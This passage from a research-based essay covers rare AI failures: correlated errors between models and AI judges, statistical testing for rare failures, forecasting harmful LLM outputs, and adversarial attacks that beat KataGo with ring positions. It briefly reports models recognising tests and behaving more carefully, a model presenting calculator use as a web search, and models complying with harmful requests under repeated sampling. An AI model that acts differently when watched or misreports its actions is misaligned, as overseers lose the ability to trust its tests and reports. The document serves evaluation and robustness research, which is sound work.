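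Kim and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They used 349 models from one public leaderboard, 71 from another, and 20 that rated job applicants' CVs. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time.

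Some of this overlap has an obvious cause, such as one model being a modified version of another. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors, so better checkers may not be more independent.

Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They adapted error consistency so that two models count as more alike when they choose the same wrong answer, not just when they fail on the same question. They also had language models grade other models' answers. One judge, Google's Gemma 2 27B, graded about 8,700 answers from each of more than 30 models. Judges tended to give higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers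 controlled for accuracy. A company that uses an AI judge's scores to choose a new model may therefore pick one that shares the judge's weaknesses.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much this matters. Suppose one model accepts a share *p* of false claims, a second accepts a share *q*, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

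*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

If a model and the model checking it each accept 10% of false claims, and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. This rises to 4.2% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for models from the same family (by one of their two methods). Choosing a checker from a different family lowered the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce the figure to 3.3%. But a checker from the same family that was wrong half as often would reduce it to 2.9%.

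The results for the 15 models they tested fit this calculation. Both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family, and 8.9% of the time in mixed pairs. By the other method, mixed pairs did slightly worse. So buying a checker from a rival company adds little protection in itself, and the checker's accuracy may matter more. Adding more checkers also helps less than you might expect. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models judging together provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

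They also propose a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. A model that answers yes to both questions must be wrong about one of them. But a model that gets both questions wrong doesn't contradict itself, so the test misses it.

By the same formula, strange errors look less threatening when a person checks the model's answers. If a person and a model are each wrong on 10% of cases, and their error consistency is 0.07, about what ResNet-50 scored in 2020, they will both be wrong on only 1.6% of cases. A disastrous error should be even easier for a person to catch, because by definition a competent person would not have made it. This assumes that the person examines the case afresh instead of approving the machine's answer, and few organisations can afford that for every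 case. If future models' errors are more like human ones, they will be easier to anticipate, but human checkers will also miss more of them.

### What would settle the point

The experiment is fairly simple for ordinary errors. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials for each decider, with questions hard enough that accuracy is around 75%. Testing the newest models this way on all 17 kinds of altered picture from 2021 would show whether the gap has closed for pictures other than silhouettes.

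Disastrous errors are too rare to affect an average, so studying them needs a different experiment. Researchers could collect the worst mistakes of a highly accurate system and of individual experts doing the same job, then give all the cases to a fresh panel of experts without revealing who had got them wrong. The panel would probably find many of the human mistakes easy to avoid, because experts have lapses too. If it found the machine's mistakes much easier to avoid than the human ones, that would provide the evidence currently missing for the view that machines fail in their own way. If it found them no easier, the case for that view would be much weaker.

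Finding enough cases is difficult. The hip network made one glaring miss in 200 fractures. At that rate, researchers would need X-rays of about 20,000 broken hips to collect 100 such misses, but the rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single error.

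## Can testing find a disastrous error before it happens?

A developer's pre-release tests are also likely to miss an error that is too rare for researchers to study. If the hip network's glaring misses had been ten times rarer, the test with 200 fractures would have had only about a one in ten chance of revealing one.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of cases, and a tester tries *n* independent cases without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

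(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To lower that limit to one in 10 million, the tester would need 30 million trials without a failure.

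Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the distance required would rise to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other ways of testing safety, because test driving alone can't provide enough evidence before the cars go on sale.

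The calculation also assumes that the car and the roads stay the same. Waymo's fleet has covered almost 275 million miles, but the company has changed its cars over those miles, for instance after the robotaxi drove into floodwater. Miles driven by the old software are good evidence about the new software only if the change introduced no new fault. Conditions matter just as much, because a failure that happens once in 10 million miles in Arizona could happen once in 10,000 miles in snow.

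In 2025, a safety researcher objected in a mailing-list message headed *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that nobody develops a car without taking many precautions first. It is more realistic to ask how much test driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. Suppose they think a car either causes one death per billion miles or has a hidden flaw that makes it cause one per 20 million. If they start out 90% sure that it has no flaw, 50 million miles without a death should make them about 99% sure, but only about 92% sure if they start out at 50%. This approach requires much less driving, but the conclusion depends heavily on the starting figure, which engineers can't check by driving.

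### Searching instead of sampling

Most of the effort in an ordinary test goes on easy cases. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for a way to skip them, testing AI agents in two simulations. In one, the agent drove a car around a randomly generated track, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In the other, it controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing pose and had to stay on its feet.

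The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts. A tester would need about 330,000 random attempts, by the rule of three, to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall. That is more than the 300,000 attempts the agent needed for its training.

The finished agent failed too rarely to show the researchers what to search for, so they used records from earlier in its training, when it was weaker and fell much more often. They trained a second network on these records to predict how risky each starting pose was. The search drew a large batch of random poses, tried the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. Predicting a pose's risk takes far less computing than simulating an attempt, so the search could discard nearly all the poses without simulating them.

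For the typical humanoid agent, the search found a fall after 33 attempts, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For the typical driving agent, the search took five attempts and random testing took about 1,000. Random testing would have taken about 77 hours to find one humanoid fall. The search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

The reduction in testing depends on the weak early versions failing in roughly the same way as the finished one. If the early versions fall when they start with their feet close together, the finished agent may still have trouble with similar poses. But if it has since learned an unusual stance with a new weakness, the earlier falls won't reveal that weakness.

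### From finding a failure to estimating how often it happens

A search picks bad cases on purpose, so the share of its cases that fail is much higher than the share in ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects for this. If a case *x* turns up in ordinary use with probability *p*(*x*), and the tester picks it with probability *q*(*x*), each failure counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a failure:

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all failures in *n* trials

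Suppose icy bends make up one in 10,000 of the situations a car meets, and a tester raises their share to one in ten in the trials. Each failure on an icy bend then counts as a thousandth of a failure. If 1,000 trials produce 20 such failures, the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000, or one in 50,000. An ordinary test with 1,000 trials would probably find none. However, if the car also fails in low sun and the tester makes low sun very unlikely in the trials, the estimate will usually be too low.

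Uesato and colleagues used this method to estimate failure rates to within a factor of three, 95% of the time. It took 750 trials for the driving agent, compared with 11,000 for random testing, and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 510,000. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent to find the most reliable. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The guided method picked a version that was more than three times as reliable.

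Language models are harder to search because there are so many possible texts. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested two approaches on three very small models. They used random inputs of a particular kind, such as strings of Spanish words, and tried to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be one specific, unlikely token. They picked tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured by running each model on more than four billion inputs, and tried to estimate those probabilities with each method using only about 65,000 runs.

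One approach was importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token. The other ran the model on ordinary inputs, recorded the numbers inside it just before it chose a token, and estimated how often those numbers would reach values that produce the rare token. This approach didn't need to find an input that produced the token. In its best version, the researchers split each record into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 real records into about four billion artificial ones. Importance sampling gave better estimates than the second approach, and both beat random sampling.

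Wu and Hilton still see promise in using internal values, because the probability of some failures is easy to calculate even when the failures are almost impossible to find. Someone who doesn't know a padlock's six-digit code can still work out that a random guess has a one in a million chance of opening it. Similarly, a model might have a secret trigger that no search would discover, but whose probability someone could calculate from how the model works.

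The main follow-up study, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), supports part of this argument. Parulekar and Liu ran the same test and found that searching the inputs often failed for the rarest tokens, giving an estimate of zero. The method that combines internal values tended to overestimate. They added a third method, which approaches the rare event in steps. If one in ten of the remaining records gets past each level, six levels are enough to estimate a probability of one in a million. This third method was usually closer to the truth when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The method that combines internal values did better when underestimates counted much more heavily, so it may suit someone checking for catastrophes.

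Other researchers have extended importance sampling from single tokens to longer outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) altered a model's internal numerical values to make it less safe, sampled answers from the altered version, and corrected for the change. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) retrained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. In the setting that was easiest to check, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling for events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion. But the larger of the two models tested had only 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than a leading commercial model.

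*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, continues the work on internal values. It reports a way to estimate a network's average output more efficiently than sampling, without running the network on any examples. So far the method works on simple, untrained networks with random weights.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

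A developer may also want to know how bad the worst case will be once a model has many more users than testers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to estimate this from a small test in which nothing has gone wrong. In most of their experiments they tried to get dangerous instructions from a model, but the method works for any behaviour that a tester can score.

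The method relies on the fact that a language model can answer the same query differently each time. Each query therefore has some probability *p* of producing the bad behaviour, even if the model behaved well when the tester tried it. The researchers convert this probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to predict record floods, suggests that for the highest scores

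ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

This is a straight line, and the researchers fit it to the ten riskiest queries in the test. In a deployment with *n* queries, the riskiest should be about one in *n*, so they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score:

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the one-in-100 query has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer and the one-in-1,000 query has a 0.1% chance. A line through these two points has *a* ≈ −8.0 and *b* ≈ −22.4. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, ln *n* is about 11.5, so the forecast score is about −1.36, which converts back to a probability of about 2%. The riskiest query in the deployment would then be about 20 times as likely to produce a harmful answer as the riskiest query in the test.

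Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on several Claude models, using tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

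A later test on real users' messages gave worse results. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took messages that a public dataset had marked as toxic and forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest message was too low for all eleven models they tested. This can happen when a small test contains no examples of a rare and especially risky kind of message. The line then describes only the ordinary messages, so extending it doesn't account for the rare ones. This is a serious weakness because disastrous errors may well come from unusual kinds of input.

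### What a search can miss

A search can only find failures that occur under conditions it can create. The search in the driving simulation could change the shape of the track, but it couldn't put a child on the road or mud on the camera. A tester who tried millions of instructions on PocketOS's coding agent might never have found the deletion, because it also depended on a powerful token in an unrelated file. Developers often retrain a model on the failures that a search has found, but according to Wu and Hilton, this generally gives weak protection against failures that a different kind of search would find.

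Jones and colleagues point out that a search may also find failures too rare to occur in practice. For example, a self-driving car might fail only when a particular pattern of 40 stickers covers a road sign, which no driver is likely to meet by chance.

Whether a rare failure matters depends partly on whether anyone wants to cause it. An attacker who knows which pattern of stickers triggers the failure can print them, however rarely that pattern occurs naturally. Amateurs who learned how to beat superhuman Go programs could use the same method repeatedly. For a system that nobody has a reason to attack, an estimate of how often the failure occurs is more useful than proof that it is possible.

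### Models that recognise a test

Another difficulty is that newer language models can often tell when someone is testing them. If a model behaves more carefully in tests, a clean result is weaker evidence of how it will behave with real users. The hip network could not tell a test from real use, since it receives only an X-ray and not the reason someone took it.

OpenAI's study of its GPT-5 series, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), measured how well a model can tell tests from real use. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked it which came from tests. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of standard tests, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. OpenAI uses some of these standard tests in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.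 Often the format made a test recognisable, for instance because the question looked like part of an exam.

A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily act on that knowledge. In tests of whether one model would scheme against its developers, its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The researchers' monitoring software also classified such thoughts as affecting the model's decisions more often in these tests than in more realistic ones.

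To address this, the researchers built tests from real conversations. They took past conversations from users who had allowed this, removed the old model's last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 judged only 5.1% of the resulting conversations to be tests, about the same share as for real conversations. The method also predicted fairly well how often the next model, GPT-5.4, would misbehave after release. The worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator but present this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

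Even a test that uses realistic conversations can miss a rare failure if it samples too few of them. As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a test of one million. Its chance of appearing is about 10%.

### One failure or many?

When a search finds a disastrous error, some people may take it as a sign that the system has many more, while others may say that the developer has found a defect and can now repair it. Either conclusion can be right, depending on the system, and further testing can help show which applies to a particular system.

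Retesting a system only on its past failures can miss others. Uesato and colleagues restarted each of the humanoid agents from every pose in which it had fallen during training. One agent had learned to handle these poses and stayed on its feet every time, but it still fell from other poses.

Testing the same system more thoroughly can also show that a failure is less isolated than it seems. Angell and colleagues gave five language models 313 harmful requests that they should refuse. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74%. The rate for the best of the five models rose from 0.3% to 18%. Small changes in wording could also make a harmful answer many times more or less likely, so a repair that works for one wording may not work for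 another. These models are much weaker than today's best, but the result is a good reason not to judge a model safe from a single answer.

Evidence that a repair worked has to come from tests that were not used to make it. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models not to reveal a password, using a score based only on the first token of each reply. A model could have improved its score by revealing the password a few words later, so the researchers also sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of their medium-sized models. Before training, the model revealed the password in 388 replies, and in 170 of those it did so only after the first token. After training, it revealed the password in none of the 8,064. If the replies count as independent trials, the rule of three puts the remaining failure rate below about one in 2,700 for prompts of this kind. This is strong evidence that training removed the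 leaks rather than moving them to later in the reply.

Two teams can also search separately and use the overlap between their findings to estimate the total number of faults. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 25, and ten are on both lists, there are probably about 20 × 25 ÷ 10 = 50 faults. If only one is on both lists, the estimate rises to 500. The teams should use different methods, because two similar searches will find the same easy faults and make the estimate too low.

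## What adversarial testing found in superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is one of the most thoroughly studied cases of a highly skilled system with a glaring weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. Amateurs can easily beat that same opponent. A lost game harms nobody, so KataGo's blunders are disastrous only within Go. But a competent person would not make them, and researchers could provoke them thousands of times, edit the positions and retrain the program, which they can't do with a car crash.

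### The rules that matter

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A single stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, so four enemy stones can capture it.

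A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. If two opposing groups are trapped against each other and neither has two eyes, the one with more liberties usually captures the other. A player may pass instead of placing a stone. Two passes in a row end the game, and whoever holds more of the board wins.

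### How KataGo learns and searches

David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and anyone can download it. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program learns by playing millions of games against itself, looking ahead before each move. It then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the results of looking ahead and its win estimates match who won. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million games.

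To look ahead, KataGo builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. Each addition is called a visit. When KataGo has to decide which move *c* to explore next, it picks the one with the highest value of

*V*(*c*) + *α* × *P*(*c*) × √*N* ÷ (1 + *n*(*c*))

Here *V*(*c*) is the average win estimate for the positions explored after move *c*, *P*(*c*) is the probability the network gives that move, *N* is the number of positions explored so far, and *n*(*c*) is how many of them came after *c*. The constant *α* sets how much the search explores. The second term adds a bonus for promising moves that the search has explored little.

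Suppose *α* is 1 and a move needs a bonus of 0.1 before KataGo will try it for the first time. If the network gives the move a probability of 1%, this happens after about 100 visits. If the network gives it 0.01%, it takes about a million. So more search can correct the network's mistakes, but the same network guides the search and evaluates the positions it reaches.

Without any search, KataGo plays like a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it passes the best humans at around 128 visits a move. At 512 visits, its rating is more than 600 points above the top human player's, which means winning about 97% of games by the standard rating formula.

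### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained a network, the adversary, from scratch by having it play Go against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it. It learned only from its own turns in each game, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. An ordinary Go program looks ahead by using its own network to predict its opponent's moves. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

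The adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo, because losing every game to a strong version would have given it little to learn from. Once it was winning more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger version.

The first successful adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It claimed one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo then passed and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules in use, KataGo got no points for an empty area that also bordered the adversary's stray stones, so it lost. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's.

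Human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and removed them before counting. Some people therefore suspected that KataGo was just following human customs. Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off the settings for human-style play, and that KataGo had trained under much the same rules they used. Still, the trick worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all, so it matters less than what came next.

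It was also easy to stop. The researchers barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. But the patch created a new weakness. In some positions, whoever plays first loses stones, so the best move is to pass. Another adversary learned to set up such positions against the patched KataGo, which could not pass and so lost its stones.

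### The circular-group attack

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program, gradually raising KataGo's search to 131,072 visits a move. This took about 2,223 days of graphics processor time, or 14% of the computing that went into KataGo. The new adversary won without the passing trick. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it first built a small group that KataGo surrounded. KataGo's surrounding stones joined into a ring, and the adversary then surrounded the ring from outside and filled its liberties.

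KataGo missed many chances to save the ring. For most of the game it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often dropped only one move before the capture. By then it was too late to save the stones, and losing so many decided the game.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits a move. It won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits a move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million. With only 50 games, the true win rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even so, KataGo lost more often than not at a level of search that takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

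KataGo beats professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, but amateurs beat the adversary, so it doesn't win by being good at Go. Some theorists had expected such loops, like the one in rock-paper-scissors, to become rare among strong players of games like Go.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. In the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek gives the score as 14 wins in 15 games. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which are free stones placed before the game starts. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

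The attack also works on other programs. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should not win any games against such programs. Human players adapted the attack much more successfully, and have used it to beat both programs and several others. An attacker could therefore practise on a program that is free to download, then use what they learned against one whose owner keeps it secret.

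### Counting liberties around a ring

The best-known explanation comes from KataGo's creator, David Wu. KataGo then used a convolutional network, in which each point on the board receives information only from neighboring points at each layer, so information about a distant stone travels one step per layer. Wu compares this to a game of telephone and suggests that the network learned to count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone.

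This works for a line of stones. In a row of three stones with two, one and one liberties, the middle stone receives a count of two from the left and one from the right, adds its own one, and gets the correct total of four. The right stone receives three from the left and adds its own one, which also makes four.

In a ring, the count never reaches an end. For example, 16 stones around a space three points wide might have only four liberties between them, each next to a different stone. Each stone adds its own liberties to the count from its neighbour and passes the total on clockwise. After 16 steps, one full lap, the count is correctly four. But nothing records which liberties have already been included, so the next lap adds them again. The count reaches eight after 32 steps and 12 after 48. If the surrounding enemy group has six liberties, the ring is losing the race by four to six, but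 the network would judge it to be winning comfortably.

A correct method would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted, and little in training would push a network to learn anything so complicated. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one in 1,000 natural games, and when one decides a game between top professionals, it usually makes the Go news. In another thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, luigi quotes Wu as saying that when a ring does appear, it often survives anyway, so the wrong method still gives the right answer. Small rings around a single eye are common, and the network handles them well because a few layers can take in the whole shape.

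A reader doubted Wu's explanation because KataGo can solve other problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports the explanation, because KataGo fails only when a large ring is present. He had compared positions in which a group formed a closed ring around enemy stones with positions in which the ring had a gap. KataGo consistently misjudged the closed rings and had no trouble with the broken ones, even when the enemy stones inside were just as trapped. Whether most of the ring's liberties were inside or outside made no difference.

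KataGo also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, so Wu could see which stones it wrongly rated as safe. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he adds some evidence from small networks he had trained years earlier, which had too few layers to carry information across the whole board. When a long group had two eyes at one end, these networks rated the stones near the eyes as safe but not the distant ones. This suggests that information travels step by step through such networks, but it does not show that the count goes wrong in the way Wu describes.

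The edited positions are strong evidence that a closed ring triggers the blunder, because the network blunders when the ring is closed and stops when it is opened. They are weaker evidence about why the network blunders, since a network using a different faulty method might also fail on rings. Wu was more than 70% confident in the broad account, but told the forum "Definitely it's not proven!"

Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal values for two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring. The values were fairly similar up to layer 25. At layer 26, a few channels (sets of values that the network keeps for every point on the board) differed sharply. In a later KataGo that had trained on such positions, these channels' values for the closed ring had shifted in much the same way as when the researchers broke the ring.

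This shows where to look for the fault, but not that those channels hold a count of liberties. A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero's network, warns that overcounting may happen in some contexts and not others, which would make it harder to analyse.

### A program without convolution

If passing information between neighbours causes the problem, a network that doesn't rely on it should do better. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which every point can receive information directly from every other point. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would avoid the fault.

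The new program learned by self-play, without KataGo's games. At 32,768 visits a move, it played about as well as the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. But it still misjudged rings, even on a small 11-by-11 board. After further training against the program, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits.

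Convolution alone therefore can't be the cause. The other half of Wu's explanation, that rings are too rare in self-play for a program to learn about them, fits the new result better. A transformer could in principle process the whole ring at once, but it may still learn a simpler method if that method nearly always works. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, and suggest that a program that only plays copies of itself gains little from exploring unusual positions. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because all the programs they studied had learned by self-play.

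The design of the network may still make some difference. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other alternated between convolution and transformer layers. They tested both on positions from 24 games that the original adversary had played. The estimated chance that the attack would work was 70% for the convolutional network and 24% for the mixed one. However, they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and new adversaries defeated the other defences.

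### Rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers responded to the attack by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play training games, from December 2022, in positions where a ring attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found new kinds of ring. Wu noted in early 2023 that KataGo had improved mostly in positions a few moves before the capture. Learning to avoid the moves that led there would take longer, because the program has to recognise that a position is lost before it can learn to avoid it.

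The extra training worked well against the original adversary. By May 2023, that adversary won none of its 50 games against one of the new versions at 32 visits a move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it started winning again with a slightly different ring. The same thing happened to later versions of KataGo.

| Program | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
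|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, with no defence | 97.3% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| KataGo in May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| KataGo in December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo in May 2024 | – | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | – | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues, with the 27% figure from *Adversarial policies in Go*. No defence in the table held once someone trained an adversary against it. The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the table doesn't show whether KataGo was getting better or worse.

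Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift attack" that didn't use a ring. The adversary led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then needed to capture one stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made the capture illegal, and the adversary used the delay to rescue a group that had been effectively dead. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

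A single round of repairs might fail because it covers too few attacks, so the researchers ran nine rounds, starting from the undefended KataGo of 2022. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, using that adversary in 18% of its games and self-play in the rest, and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo was good at beating all the earlier adversaries. But the last adversary, with about a quarter as much training as the final KataGo, won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

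All the adversaries in this contest attacked rings that differed in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences are minor to a human player, who finds every version about equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned each version more or less separately.

Another participant in the discussion of Wu's explanation had earlier described how such a contest might go on forever. KataGo might learn to guard against rings in the top left corner, so the adversary would move to the top right, and KataGo would learn about that corner but forget the first one. In the experiment, the adversary did keep finding new rings, but KataGo did not forget the old ones, so there is some hope that the adversary will eventually run out of new ones.

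The researchers also trained a new adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds. It used less than 5% as much computing as the final KataGo and won 81% of games at 512 visits, again by attacking a ring. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and more training didn't help. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at that number of visits, so the defence had made attacks harder.

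KataGo had played more than 95 million training games by July 2026, according to its training page. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reported in *Transformers are here* (2026) that the project released transformer networks in August 2026 that misread complicated fights less often. No one seems to have published a test of these networks against an adversary trained to beat them. The 2024 result is a reason not to assume that they are safe from rings, but they are much stronger than the transformer in that experiment, and KataGo's developers have had years to collect examples of the attack.

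### Skill and worst-case performance

Go should have been a favourable case for the idea that better average performance also improves the worst case. The rules are simple, an attacker can only place stones or pass, and a program that trains by trying to beat itself should discover many of its own weaknesses. KataGo was also far better than people at Go as they usually play it, so a general lack of ability can't explain why it played one kind of position very badly.

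Supporters of the second view could reply that this was still a lack of ability, though a narrow one, and that training reduced it. The results partly support this reply. Tseng and colleagues set three standards for a program that resists attack well: it should not lose through blunders that a person would avoid, attacking it should take a lot of computing power, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching more. The defended versions of KataGo still failed the first standard but did better on the other two. The case is evidence against the hope that a company can make a system safe just by raising its general skill, without looking for particular weaknesses.

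The win rates are also weak evidence of how often KataGo fails in normal use, because an opponent trained to beat it steered the game for a hundred moves or more towards the one kind of position that KataGo misjudges. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, though players had used KataGo for years. Wu had noticed around 2020 or 2021 that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and probably a third program misjudged rings, but nobody had then shown that an opponent could force the mistake in almost every game.

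Such a weakness, like the sticker pattern on a road sign, matters most where someone gains from triggering it, as criminals would with a bank's fraud detector. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually easy to exploit. A Go opponent has a whole game to prepare the trap, while someone attacking a fraud detector may have only a few transactions before the bank blocks the account.

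Some of the remedies discussed earlier would not have helped KataGo. It predicted a near-certain win until just before it lost, so a rule that passed uncertain positions to a person would have done so too late. A human partner who knew about rings could have helped, since even novices can learn to spot the danger. But until the adversary revealed the weakness, a partner would have had little reason to overrule a program that plays much better than any person.

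Tseng and colleagues think a full defence may still be possible. In their nine-round contest, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. If researchers could find attacks with less computing, they could train KataGo on many more of them, and it might learn what all rings have in common. They also suggest training a program against a varied group of opponents instead of copies of itself, or letting it keep learning while someone is attacking it. KataGo did not learn between games in these experiments, so an opponent could beat it with the same trick every time. A person would probably have become suspicious after losing a few rings.

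## Do disastrous errors fade as language models improve?

Extra training made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove its weakness. Language models have improved much faster than Go programs did, so they are a good test of whether disastrous errors disappear as average performance rises.

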